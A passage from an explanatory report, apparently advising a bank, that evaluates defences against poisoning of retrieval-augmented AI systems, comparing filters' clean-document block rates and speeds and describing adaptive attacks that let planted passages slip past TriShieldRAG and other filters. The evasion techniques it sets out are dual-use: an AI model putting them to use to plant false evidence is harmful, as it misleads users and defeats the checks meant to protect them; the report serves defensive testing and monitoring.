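| Duplicate filter | 3.9% | under 0.001 s |
| RAGDefender | 5.7% | 0.02 s |
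| RAGuard | 9.8% | 0.49 s |
| DRS | 10.3% | under 0.001 s |
| TrustRAG clustering | 24.4% | 0.13 s |
| Contradiction check | 42.0% | 7.26 s |

Results vary widely around the averages. TrustRAG's clustering blocked 1.4% of clean medical documents and 66.5% of clean financial ones, so a figure from one collection is a poor guide to another. DRS was set to block 1% of clean documents but blocked ten times as many, so the target rate is not a reliable estimate of the actual one. The contradiction check is modelled on ReliabilityRAG but seems to compare whole passages instead of the answers drawn from them, so its 42% result is weak evidence against the original system.

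These rates come from searches that also returned poisoned documents. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that its clustering filter removed 0% to 10% of clean documents, also measured during attacks. The filter removes at most one cluster per question. During an attack, that cluster is usually the planted one, but without an attack, any cluster it removes contains only clean documents. The bank should separately measure how often the filter removes clean documents on ordinary questions.

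Published speeds may not be directly comparable either. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which introduced RAGDefender, reports an average time of 0.77 seconds for it and 9.55 seconds for RobustRAG. RAGDefender's time barely changed with the language model, so it probably excludes generating the answer, which RobustRAG's time includes. Kumar and Sahaym report an even lower time of 0.02 seconds, at least partly because they used a much smaller embedding model.

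Rival defences also need reasonable settings. In the first comparison by Bin Munir and colleagues, RobustRAG answered only 5% of attacked HotpotQA questions correctly. In a smaller test of 30 questions, it answered 53% correctly with the original keyword threshold and 67% with a different one. The threshold therefore explains only part of the difference, but the 5% was clearly a poor measure of what RobustRAG can do.

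### Letting the attacker respond

TriShieldRAG shows how much step 8 can change a result. It screens documents as they enter the knowledge base, re-ranks retrieved documents by trust, and has three models from different companies vote on the answer. Against standard PoisonedRAG passages on the full Natural Questions collection, it cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%.

Mohanty and colleagues then changed the attack by leaving out the question and giving each document an ordinary title. All 500 planted documents passed the entry screen, and ASR on Natural Questions was 62% with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA the figures were 85% and 86%. Leaving out the question also weakened the attack, so the undefended system must be tested against the adapted version too. The researchers conclude that the defence did harm on Natural Questions, but the repeated trials used the same 100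 questions, so the 6-point gap may not hold for other questions.

A log of each stage showed what had gone wrong. The entry screen had given every standard poisoned document a score of exactly 0.5, equal to its threshold, solely because the document contained the question. Without the question, the score was zero. The later stages had added almost nothing to the original result. The three models agreed most strongly when all five passages were planted and the attack success rate was 99%, because they were all given the same false evidence. When there was no attack, disagreements over wording led the system to discard a clean document on 11 of 100 questions.

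Developers' own adaptive tests are often weaker than this. Cheng and colleagues tried only rewording. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* tried synonyms, paraphrases and passages with low similarity to one another, and the attack success rate stayed at or below 15%.

Kumar and Sahaym tested their own filter against an attacker who rewrote each passage using up to 500 queries to the filter, learning each time only whether the passage got through. Of the passages that the retriever still returned, 97.7% passed the filter. The same passages raised RAGuard's miss rate from 16% to 90% and RAGDefender's from 0% to 37%. TrustRAG's clustering missed only 7%, but it also blocked 49% of clean documents.

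Part of the rise in RAGuard's miss rate probably comes from removing the question from the passages. The paper describes the starting passages as lacking the question, but their miss rates closely match those for passages that include it. But an attacker who tuned passages to RAGuard itself might push the miss rate above 90%. The bank's colleague in step 8 should therefore attack the filter the bank will use, with as many attempts as a patient fraudster could make.

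### What to watch after deployment

A filter that passes the test can still get worse as documents, models and attackers change. There is no settled method for tracking this. In *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) quote practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on how to do it.

The bank can start with figures its logs already contain: the share of documents blocked from each source, the share of questions left without evidence, the number of refusals, and the time the filter adds. A sudden rise in blocked help pages probably means someone has changed a template, while a rise in blocked posts from new accounts may mean an attack. Staff should also review a random sample of blocked documents each week to estimate how many were clean.

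Missed poison is much harder to measure by sampling. In the earlier example, the filter lets through 10 poisoned documents and about 94,900 clean ones, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 9,500 documents to find one that is poisoned. A more practical test is to plant known false posts in the frozen copy every month and count how many reach the model. On the live system, staff can ask the same questions every day, such as the one about lost cards, and compare the replies with records kept outside the knowledge base.

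Changing the embedding model, the language model or the way the system splits documents can shift a filter's scores. After any such change, staff should set the threshold again using recent clean documents and repeat the full test before the new version reaches customers.
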